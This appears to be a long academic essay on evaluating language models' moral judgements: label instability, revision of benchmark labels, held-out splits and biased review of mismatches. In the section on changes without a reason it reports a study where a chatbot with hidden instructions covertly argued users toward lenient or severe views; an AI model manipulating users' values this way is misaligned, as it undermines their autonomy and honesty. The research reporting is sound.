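Discussions of moral benchmarks often run together three claims: that there is no moral truth, that reasonable people disagree about morality, and that there is a moral truth but no label is final. These are different. Two doctors can reasonably disagree about a patient who has a definite disease, so disagreement does not show that there is no truth. And people can all agree on a label that they later have good reason to give up. The criticisms need different claims:

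| Criticism | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ethics has no correct answers to test against (LaCroix and Luccioni) | No moral truth, or at least no right to assume one |
| A test set leaves out rare situations (LaCroix and Luccioni) | None of the three claims |
| One reference verdict is a poor standard for a hard case (Snoswell and colleagues) | Reasonable disagreement |
| ETHICS has bad labels and does not test the theories it names (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin) | None of the three claims |
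| Further reflection could overturn any label (the argument from reflective equilibrium) | No final labels |

The difference matters because fixing one problem may not fix another. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contested cases, which largely avoided reasonable disagreement but kept any mistake that nearly all the annotators shared. If there is no moral truth, more careful labelling will not create one, and researchers can at best describe accurately what they measure. If there is a truth but no label is final, careful labelling is worth the effort, and researchers should expect to correct some labels later.

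### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Two people can agree that an act was wrong and disagree about why. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) studied this with 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part. Three people and seven language models labelled each item and gave reasons. Three leading models of 2025, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of items. The people agreed with one another about as often, so these models performed at about human level by the usual standard of matching verdicts.

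The reasons matched much less well. When annotators judged an act wrong in the commonsense part, they chose one or more principles from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and telling the truth. Overlap is the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap between people and models was 0.350.

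People who agree about a verdict often explain it differently. The average overlap between one person and another was only 0.420, and the models differed from people only a little more than people differed from one another. That difference is therefore weak evidence that models reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. The three leading models were much more alike, with an overlap of 0.687.

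The deontology part of the test gives better evidence of a real difference between people and models. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that he doesn't have to, because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across this part of the test, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models seem to have reacted more to the theft than to the question about the toll. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so it is hard to know how many other people would agree with them.

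Reasons matter partly because they help us predict verdicts in new cases. Suppose two models give the same verdict, that Ann should keep her promise to visit a friend in hospital. One model's stated reason is that the friend would be hurt if Ann did not come, and the other's is that Ann promised. If the friend has forgotten the promise and would rather sleep, their verdicts may differ. A test made up only of ordinary promises would give both models the same score.

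Haas and colleagues make a related distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. The terms come from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge in particular situations (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). Haas and colleagues think that existing tests mostly measure performance, and that evidence of competence would better predict how a model will behave in new situations.

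They describe three obstacles to testing for competence. First, a model may repeat moral reasoning from its training data, which probably includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so they want unfamiliar questions. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Second, many considerations bear on a moral question and many others do not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers could vary both kinds of detail and check whether the model's answer changes only when it should. Third, moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and the team admits that no clever test will remove this obstacle.

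Some details are irrelevant on any moral view, so a model whose moral choices depend on them is making an error. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could shift when the names of the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Deciding whether other details are relevant takes a moral judgement. People disagree about whether it matters that a stranger in need lives far away, or that a person in danger is one's own child. If a tester marks a model down for giving weight to distance, the label is now "distance is irrelevant", and further reflection could overturn it like any other moral verdict. The same problem affects rubrics, which list the considerations a good answer should mention. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that human-written rubrics have left out some reasonable considerations,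 so a low score may result from a flaw in the rubric.

Stated reasons are also weak evidence about what produced a verdict. A model can give a good justification that had no influence on its answer, as people sometimes do. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models for justifications, but none checked whether the justifications were the basis for the verdicts.

### Company documents as the standard

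AI companies increasingly write down the values they want their models to have. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. A tester can check whether a model's answers conform to such a document. This follows LaCroix and Luccioni's recommendation to make clear what the values are and whose they are. The document also provides the written requirements that a moral test otherwise lacks, so testers who disagree about a label can consult the text.

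A specification's text will not always settle whether a model followed it. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Testers can easily check whether a model followed a formatting rule, but to check whether it showed care for a user who wants to hide a gambling debt from his wife, they have to decide what care requires, and they may disagree about that as much as about any other moral question.

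Such a score also applies to only one version of the document. Suppose a model conforms to the text in 92 of 100 cases, and the company then revises the text so that ten of those 92 cases require a different answer. The same model now scores 82. The company could also raise the score by rewriting the text to fit what the model already does, which is close to Hare's complaint about Rawls's theory and Rawls's intuitions. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore give the date of the version and, if the text has changed since, the reasons for the change.

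Both companies treat their documents as unfinished. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said it expected to revise that one too. A model that conformed perfectly to the January text would reproduce any mistakes in it that Anthropic later corrects.

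## How often moral labels change, and what that does to a score

Researchers can measure how often people change their moral verdicts by asking them the same questions again. Benchmark builders usually ask each annotator about a case only once and use that answer in the label. The few studies that asked again found that people hardly ever change their verdicts on clear cases but change them quite often on hard ones, even within two weeks.

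### Asking the same people again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five others. One was the footbridge case, and in another a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories less recognisable.

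The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second ones exactly. About half the ratings changed. In 14% of cases the answer crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. These answers moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small shift around the middle. The share of answers that crossed the midpoint was 8% for the surgeon case and 20% for a case about diverting poisonous gas. When 241 participants answered a third time a week later, the correlation with their second answers was 0.74, and 12% of answers crossed the midpoint.

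*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic problem. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how many dependents they had. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and facts reordered. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

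In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs of patients that nearly everyone agreed about. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial cases across both studies, though the rates the paper reports for individual cases run from about 5% to 14%.

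These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who chooses patient A in eight of ten sessions counts as 80% stable. But two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain one answer of each kind. A benchmark builder who asks her only once has a one in five chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, and found that people changed their answers most often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. These close calls also reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to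 the other.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated this design with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. People changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

For each participant, the researchers then trained a small neural network on 80% of the choices and tested it on the rest. They sorted participants by how steady their answers were, and by how steady the weights behind those answers seemed to be. The network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both ways than for people who were steady in both. For GPT-2, an old language model which they trained on many participants' answers together, the difference was 5 points. When they trained a network on one session and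 tested it on later ones, its errors on the unsteady group increased over time in three of the four comparisons.

Some of this error comes from inconsistency in people's own answers. If a person gives her usual answer 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will match her only 85% of the time. A model could do better only by predicting when she will answer differently.

Combining several people's verdicts into one label removes much of this noise. If five annotators each have an 86% chance of giving the same verdict, independently of one another, the majority will give the other verdict only about 2% of the time. But this works only if most annotators lean the same way. On one of the kidney pairs in Boerstler's second study, people chose one patient 53% of the time, so a second vote could easily have gone the other way. Rawls's stability condition would exclude a case like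 that.

### Changes with and without a reason

Researchers should ignore changes that are only noise, but a revised judgement may be a good reason to change the label. So it matters how much of the change in these studies was noise and how much was revision.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of revision in three ways. They expected a change made for a reason to last, but people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had about five times the odds of crossing it again the next week. They expected open-minded and reflective people to change more, but scores on three measures of these traits predicted change weakly or not at all. They also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Only 16% said yes, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals. As the researchers say, none of these checks is conclusive,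 partly because people are often wrong about why they changed their answers.

The spread of reversals across people also looks like noise. All six dilemmas ask whether to sacrifice one person for several, so someone who had changed her mind about that principle should have reversed several answers. If each answer independently had a 14% chance of reversing, about 40% of people would reverse none, 40% one, 16% two and 3% three. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 4%.

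Some of the changes in the kidney study are harder to interpret. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered most to them. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

A change can also last without being a revision. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed each act with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. Where it argued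 for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot.

High ratings tend to drift towards the middle by chance, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the change. The side the chatbot argued depended on the participant's first rating, not on the merits of the case, so it would be odd to treat the new ratings as better labels just because they lasted.

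### What short retests miss

In the retests, people answered the same questions again without anything new to consider. This measures noise well, but it shows little about how many verdicts people would revise after hearing a good argument. British people asked in 1950 about sex between men would probably have given much the same answers two weeks later, but many of their grandchildren would give the opposite answer.

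Some experiments have tested the effect of arguments directly. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned some discussion groups in four large philosophy courses in California to read an article against eating meat and discuss it for 50 minutes, while the other groups did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The meat groups also changed what they bought. The share of their larger food purchases on campus that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity groups' share stayed at 52%.

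The 14-point difference happens to equal the reversal rate for the sacrificial dilemmas, but the retest counted changes in either direction, which can largely cancel out over many people. The 14 points are a net shift towards one verdict, so adding annotators to a benchmark will not remove it.

A shift like this can reverse a majority label. The same researchers ran a similar lesson with 730 students for *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% after it, according to a summary with the same title by Faunalytics, a research group that works with animal advocates. A label for whether most of these students agreed would have changed from no to yes.

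Even here, it is unclear how much of the change was revision. The students had read only one side of the debate, and vegetarians led all the meat discussions in the first study. Agreement ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who led the discussion, though everyone had read the same article. The article on charity did not make students more critical of spending money on luxuries.

Other evidence suggests that arguments move some verdicts much more than others. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. Across 12 controversies, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale and crossed its midpoint more often. Views about eating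 meat changed a lot, while views about abortion barely moved. The students chose their own courses, but the two groups started with similar views.

Shorter interventions may change fewer judgements. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues showed people reasons for or against a choice they had just made in a dilemma, and found that the reasons usually didn't change it. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral ratings for actions shown in pictures, asked annotators to confirm a rating whenever a model's rating differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. The annotators changed only 366 of 5,284 ratings (6.9%). This is probably a low estimate of what reflection would change, because they heard only that a model disagreed, without an argument.

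### What reversed labels do to a score

Suppose every label is yes or no, and a model matches a share a of them. People later reverse a share r of all the labels. Let q be the share of those reversed labels that the model had matched. The model loses a point wherever it had matched the old label, which is a share rq of the whole test. It gains a point wherever it had not, which is a share r(1 − q). Its new accuracy is

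a + r(1 − q) − rq = a + r(1 − 2q).

The score falls if the model had matched more than half of the reversed labels, and rises if it had matched fewer than half.

For example, suppose model A scores 92%, model B scores 88%, and people later reverse 10% of the labels. A had matched the original label in all of the reversed cases, so q = 1 and its score falls by 10 points to 82%. B had matched only 40% of them, so q = 0.4 and its score rises by 2 points to 90%. B now leads by 8 points instead of trailing by 4, though neither model has changed. Of the 12 answers per 100 that were originally marked wrong for B, six match the revised labels.

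B could not overtake A if the reversals were unrelated to the models' answers. Each model would have matched the same share of the reversed labels as of the rest, so q would equal a. A would fall to 83.6% and B to 80.4%, which narrows A's lead to 3.2 points. For B to overtake A, A's q has to exceed B's by more than A's original lead divided by 2r. With 10% of labels reversed and a 4-point lead, that means a difference of more than 0.2.

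When people revise moral labels for a reason, the revision may well change which of two models scores higher. A model that closely imitates the annotators will also have learned their blind spots, so when people discover one and reverse the affected labels, the model will lose points on nearly all of them. Another model may have scored worse on the original labels because it picked up a different view from its training data. If the revised labels match that view, it gains points even if it had no good reason for its answers.

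A model's new score depends on both r and which labels change. If people reverse 10% of the labels, model A could end up anywhere from 82% to 98%. It would reach 98% if, in every 100 cases, the reversed labels included all eight of its mistakes and two of its matches. Adding more test cases reduces the ordinary margin of error but not this range.

### When labels change together

If a model matches all 1,000 labels in a test, and each label has a 5% chance that people later reverse it, the model's score against the revised labels will be 95% on average. If the labels change independently, the standard deviation, or typical spread around that average, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), which is about 0.7 percentage points.

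Suppose instead that the labels come in ten blocks of 100, and that people reverse either a whole block or none of it. Each label still has a 5% chance of reversal, and the average score is still 95%. The score now depends on only ten independent events, so its standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10), or about 6.9 points. The model has a 59.9% chance of keeping its perfect score, a 31.5% chance of falling to 90%, and an 8.6% chance of falling to 80% or lower.

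This makes a large difference to anyone who sets a pass mark:

| How the labels change | Standard deviation | Chance of falling below 93% | Chance of falling below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7 points | About 0.2% | Almost zero |
| In ten blocks of 100 | 6.9 points | 40.1% | 8.6% |

This matters even when the labels are only weakly correlated. If the correlation between any two labels in the same block is 0.1, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as for independent labels, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

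Labels change together when they depend on the same principle. Suppose annotators choose between kidney patients by giving one point for each year of life gained and three for each dependent child. They will prefer a childless patient who would gain ten more years than a mother of two, by 10 points to 6. If they later decide that each child should count for six points, they will prefer the mother by 12 to 10. They will also reverse every other choice in which the extra years outweigh the children at three points each but not at six. They will still prefer the childless patient if that patient would gain 20 more years than the mother.

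A new moral principle reverses a whole block of labels only if no other consideration in those cases is strong enough to support the old verdicts. If people decided that factory farming makes ordering meat wrong, a hundred test items about ordering different meat dishes would probably change together, but an item about a starving man who eats a chicken would probably keep its label.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to moral change over centuries. Its simulated annotators judge by weighing six moral concerns, such as loyalty and purity, and the weights differ for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. All of an annotator's verdicts depend on the same six weights, so changing one weight can reverse many verdicts at once. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the simulation is not evidence of how often such reversals happen.

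There is a little evidence from real people that related moral judgements change together. In the first experiment by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the meat groups gave stricter answers than the charity groups on whether eating meat is unethical, whether they planned to avoid it, and whether they should feel guilty for eating it. The two groups did not detectably differ on six questions about casual sex and illegal music downloads. However, the three meat questions are so similar that their answers would be expected to change together. None of these studies measured how strongly the verdicts in a typical benchmark would do so.

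Testers who set a pass mark can prepare for changes in moral labels by grouping the cases by the principle that seems to decide them, then working out what the model would score if people reversed their judgements on each group in turn. If the model passes only as long as one disputed principle holds, the testers should say so. Adding cases helps only if the new cases depend on different principles.

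Raising the pass mark does not solve the problem, because it can fail a model that already gives the answers people will later accept. Suppose people will later reverse the labels in one of the ten blocks. One model matches all the current labels, while another already gives the later answers on that block and matches the current labels everywhere else. With a pass mark of 95%, the first model passes today with 100% and the second fails with 90%. After the revision, the first scores 90% and the second 100%. But from today's score alone, testers cannot tell the second model from one that is simply wrong about that block.

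## Holding judgements back, and correcting them after the test

A held-out verdict can help show whether a model has learned something general, even if people later overrule the verdict, because a model that has merely memorised other verdicts will match a new one only by luck. Philosophers who build moral theories can also fit them too closely to familiar cases, but they don't normally hold any judgements back.

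### Overfitting in moral philosophy

A model overfits when it follows its training data so closely that it picks up accidents in the data and predicts new cases less well. In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers argues that moral theories can have this fault too. On this view, many theories work like scientific models. A philosopher enters the plain facts of a trolley case, for example, and gets a prediction about whether a bystander ought to divert the trolley. A moral model only has to predict well and may simplify or even be false, unlike a moral law, which would make the act right or wrong and have no exceptions.

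Powers's main example is Kant. One version of Kant's basic moral principle is that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means. This applies equally to men and women, so it seems to imply that the unequal marriages of his time were wrong. But most people around Kant thought such marriages were fine, and he held that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers compares this claim about husbands to an extra parameter that makes a model fit one more data point. The claim has no other justification, and it leads to further bad predictions, for example that unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life are acceptable.

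Powers suspects that philosophers still do this. When a theory gives the wrong answer about a case, they usually revise the theory, and then somebody invents another case. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations of their own. In one, a tractor is also heading for the five people, and the person hit by the diverted trolley would stop the tractor.

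Powers doubts that a held-out test would work in ethics, and asks how we would choose the judgements to hold back and whether we have enough good ones to spare. It is also hard to tell when a moral model has failed, because we can't check its prediction about a trolley problem the way a forecaster can check for clouds by looking at the sky.

A single philosopher does have too few cases to hold some back for a useful test. If Kamm held back five of her 25 cases, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 61 percentage points. Specialists also know all the famous cases, so they can't build a theory without being influenced by them. Benchmark builders have far more cases to hold back, though many of their labels may be poor.

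The Kant example points to a more serious problem, which is that people can share a mistake. Suppose Kant had asked his neighbours for verdicts on 100 new cases, ten of them about the authority of husbands, and his principle matched all the verdicts except those ten. With the extra claim about husbands, it would have matched all 100, so a held-out test would have favoured the addition that Powers objects to. Holding judgements back protects a theory from fitting accidents, such as one tired person's odd answer. But the neighbours' mistake about marriage was consistent, so a theory that included it would predict their verdicts better.

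Powers thinks philosophers should restrict the cases a theory has to fit, giving priority to those that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the original trolley case and the footbridge case. The tractor case seems to need an extra clause, so if a model answers it badly, perhaps nobody should have applied the model to it. Powers doesn't say how simple the rule must be, and allows that some complicated cases may matter for other reasons.

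This restriction would reduce the pressure to add special clauses, but it probably would not have helped Kant. "A husband has authority over his wife" is a simple rule that generated many ordinary cases in the eighteenth century. Powers suggests that a more rigid model would not have admitted data about existing inequality, but Kant would have needed a reason to distrust those data before excluding them. The restriction also lets theorists easily dismiss awkward counterexamples as too complicated, so they should decide what counts as too complicated before they know which cases cause trouble. Tests of AI models should keep complicated cases, perhaps scored separately, because users will ask about them.

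### Three ways to split the cases

Which judgements to hold back depends on what the tester wants to find out. In a random split, the tester picks the held-out cases at random from the whole collection, and a good score shows that the model can predict the same people's verdicts on the same kinds of case. Near-copies are the usual source of contamination. If one version of a story is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model that has memorised the first can match the verdict on the second, so testers should keep all versions on the same side of the split. The model's training data may also include test cases from the internet, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

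A split by subject holds back every case about one topic, such as the treatment of animals, and trains the model on the rest. A good score suggests that the model has learned something people apply in both areas, such as a principle against causing needless suffering. A bad score is harder to interpret, because people may be failing to apply their own principles. Suppose Kant had worked out his principle from cases about lies, promises and punishment, then found that it conflicted with nearly all his neighbours' verdicts on marriage. He would have learned which cases to examine, but not whether the principle or the neighbours were wrong. A random split tends to hide such a conflict because the theorist has already seen similar cases and adjusted the theory to fit them.

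A tester can usually hold a subject back only from the later stages of a language model's training, because the text used before anyone starts to teach the model values covers nearly everything. Subjects also overlap. A case about a farmer who lies about how he keeps his hens is about both honesty and animals.

A split by time trains a model on verdicts from before some date and tests it on later ones. The later labels can include revisions that nobody had made when the training data ended, so this split comes closest to testing whether a model could have anticipated a change in people's moral views.

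### Predicting later moral views from old texts

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried this over nine centuries. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each century to stand in for the people of that time. In a test called PG-Predict, an AI system receives the moral preferences of one century after another. At each step it earns points for how closely its values match those of the stand-ins, and later centuries count for more. A perfect score is 45. The researchers measure values with a questionnaire covering 19 dimensions.

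Some systems adopted the preferences of the current century, while others extended the trend from earlier centuries into the future. Extending the trend did better with one training method (29.5 points to 23.3), but adopting current preferences did slightly better with the other (31.7 to 31.3). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Contamination from modern text is a serious problem here. The models standing in for the thirteenth century were built from Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text, and another modern model cleaned up the historical documents and translated them into modern English. The researchers acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. A system built on such a model may seem to anticipate the twentieth century because its training data already described it.

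*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch only on English text from before 1931. Later knowledge still got in, probably through misdated documents or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. An early version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. To train the model to hold a conversation, the team also had a modern Claude model grade its answers, and they concede that this inevitably shaped how the trained model behaves.

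Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. The example answers they used to teach their model to follow instructions could contain only words from a source passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They also tested how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. As expected, its predictions were worse for events after 1913. But they say that removing every trace of later knowledge remains difficult.

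Leaks of moral views are harder to detect than leaks of facts. A model that knows about Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 has clearly seen text from after its cutoff. But most moral views had a few defenders long before they became common, so a model that condemns something most people accepted in 1913 may have learned to do so from a writer of the time, from a modern footnote, or from the modern model that graded its answers. Leakage can therefore look like the moral foresight that testers hope to find.

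Even without leaks, old books are a biased sample of what people thought. *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a talk, points out that what we keep from the past depends on what we care about now. If later generations were more likely to preserve and digitise the writings of reformers they admired, a model trained on those texts would predict later moral views more easily than a reader at the time would have. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people guess how the pre-1931 model would judge morally contested situations. The paper warns that talking to such a model does not establish what people of that period believed.

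Even if all these problems were solved, a model that predicted later moral views well would not necessarily have good values, because later views are not always better. In the early twentieth century many educated people came to support eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. A model trained on text up to 1890 and tested on the opinions of 1920 would have scored higher for predicting this support.

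Views can also change direction. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) uses a survey in which the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. Some of the fall may be due to the survey's move from interviews to the web. If later views were always better, both the rise and the fall would have brought people closer to the truth about same-sex relations.

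PG-Predict gives more points for resembling later centuries and uses the total as a measure of progress. The total measures progress only if later values are better on the whole, yet Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. We may agree that later values are better, but we are then judging earlier centuries by our own views. A better reason to count the rejection of slavery as progress is that we can explain what slavery's defenders got wrong. Testers who use a split by time could therefore separate the changes they can explain in this way from those they know only to have come later.

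### When the model and the label disagree

Whichever split testers use, some of the model's answers will not match the labels. Either the model or the label may be wrong, so testers will want to review these cases. But reviewing only the mismatches biases the score. With yes-or-no labels, changing the label of a mismatch always turns it into a match, so the score can go up but never down.

For example, suppose a model matches 800 of 1,000 labels. Reviewers look at the 200 misses and decide that the model was right in 30% of them, which adds 60 matches and raises its score from 80% to 86%. If they also review the 800 matches and overturn 5% of those labels, the model loses 40 matches and its score falls to 82%, so four of the six points gained came from reviewing only the misses.

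The bias occurs even if nobody has learned anything. The last two rows below show what happens if reviewers arbitrarily reverse 14% of the labels they see, which is how often people reversed their answers in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first retest.

| What the reviewers do | Misses that become matches | Matches that become misses | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 30% of the misses and ignore the matches | 60 | 0 | 86% |
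| Change 30% of the misses and 5% of the matches | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| Change 14% of the misses at random and ignore the matches | 28 | 0 | 82.8% |
| Change 14% of all labels at random | 28 | 112 | 71.6% |

If testers asked about the remaining misses again each week, the score would pass 90% after five rounds.

MM-SCALE similarly asked annotators to confirm a rating only if it differed from a model's. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered only problems that its model had failed to solve reliably. The audit showed that the test had serious faults, but it would have been a poor basis for a corrected score, because some of the automatic checks may have accepted code that did not work.

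Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe it as the traditional way to compare a new diagnostic test with an accepted but imperfect one. Researchers investigate further only the samples on which the two tests disagree. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* shows how much this can change the results. For another bacterium that infects the lungs, the new test detected 91% of the samples that were positive on an older test and cleared 96% of those that were negative. The researchers then used a third test to resolve the disagreements, and both figures rose to 100%.

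The US Food and Drug Administration has warned against relying on this method. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reported that the agency's draft guidance called it inadequate on its own. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, includes a worked example of the method's problems.

Researchers still use versions of it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the researchers ran a third test on samples where two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed, and judged both against the majority result. Each test's own result was therefore one of the three used to decide whether it was right. The same would happen in a moral benchmark if testers settled each label by a majority of the original annotator, a new annotator and the model.

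Asking the model to reconsider does not settle the disagreement either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pressured nine models to change their answers. On factual questions, the models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, with a ratio of 1.58. On moral questions, where the benchmark's labels defined which answers were right, the ratio was 1.04, so the models were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

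### Rules for reviewing labels

The simplest safeguard is to leave the original score unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what researchers found when they investigated the samples on which the new test disagreed with the standard, but does not use those findings to recalculate the test's accuracy. People testing an AI's values could do the same and save any corrected labels for the next version of the benchmark.

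If testers do want a corrected score, they need to review matches as well as misses. Reviewing every match may be too expensive, but a small sample will not be enough. Suppose reviewers check all 200 misses in the example above and 100 of the 800 matches, and overturn five of those matches. The best estimate is that they would overturn 40 of the 800, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, or from 13 to 90 matches. The corrected score could then be anywhere from 77% to 84.7%, so the testers would not know whether it was higher or lower than the original 80%.

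Reviewers should also not know what the model answered or whether it matched the label. Rawls had a similar aim when he excluded judgements that people reached by applying the principle under test. Including matches in the review also helps hide the model's answers, because reviewers who received only misses would know that the model disagreed with every label.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that favoured deontology, or duty-based ethics. Their average score for deontological inclination rose from −0.23 before the conversation to 0.60 afterwards, and was still 0.37 at a third measurement. A reviewer who reads a model's argument before deciding may likewise reach a verdict that partly reflects the model's views.

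Blind review may keep reviewers from seeing a relevant fact that only the model's answer mentions. Suppose an annotator writes that Ann should visit her friend in hospital because she promised to, and the model's answer points out that the friend is infectious and Ann is pregnant. Reviewers should see this objection. They could first give a blind verdict with their reasons, then read the arguments for both answers without knowing which is the model's, and record whether they change their minds. If they do, the new label may well be better, but testers shouldn't credit the model for matching a label that its own argument helped to produce. They can instead check whether the model's answers include similar facts in new cases.

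Annotators can make later reviews easier by writing down their reasons when they first label a case. If a reason turns out to rest on a false belief, reviewers can correct the label without referring to the model. A written reason also shows which other labels depend on it. If reviewers come to accept Oona's later view of the surfer, they should recheck every other case about people who choose not to work, including those where the model matched the old label.

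Testers should date each set of labels and keep the old versions, along with a list of what changed and why. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in score from 80% to 82% came from a better model or from different labels. Testers should compare two models on the same version of the labels, and preferably on both the old and new versions, since a revision can change which model scores higher.

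*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) makes a similar distinction between original accuracy, which uses the labels as they stand, and corrected accuracy, which uses the labels after review. However, corrected accuracy still relies on the original label wherever an algorithm had not flagged a likely error, and it excludes cases whose true label remained unclear. In a moral benchmark, many of the hardest questions could be among these excluded cases, so testers should at least report how many there are.

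Finally, testers can keep a reserve of cases that they have never published, discussed or shown to a model, so that people can judge them without knowing what the model would say. Each case can be used this way only once, so ten tests of 1,000 cases each need 10,000 cases. Keeping the people who label the cases free of models' influence may be harder than keeping the cases unseen. If they regularly discuss moral questions with chatbots, those conversations may already have shaped their verdicts, even on a case that no model has seen.

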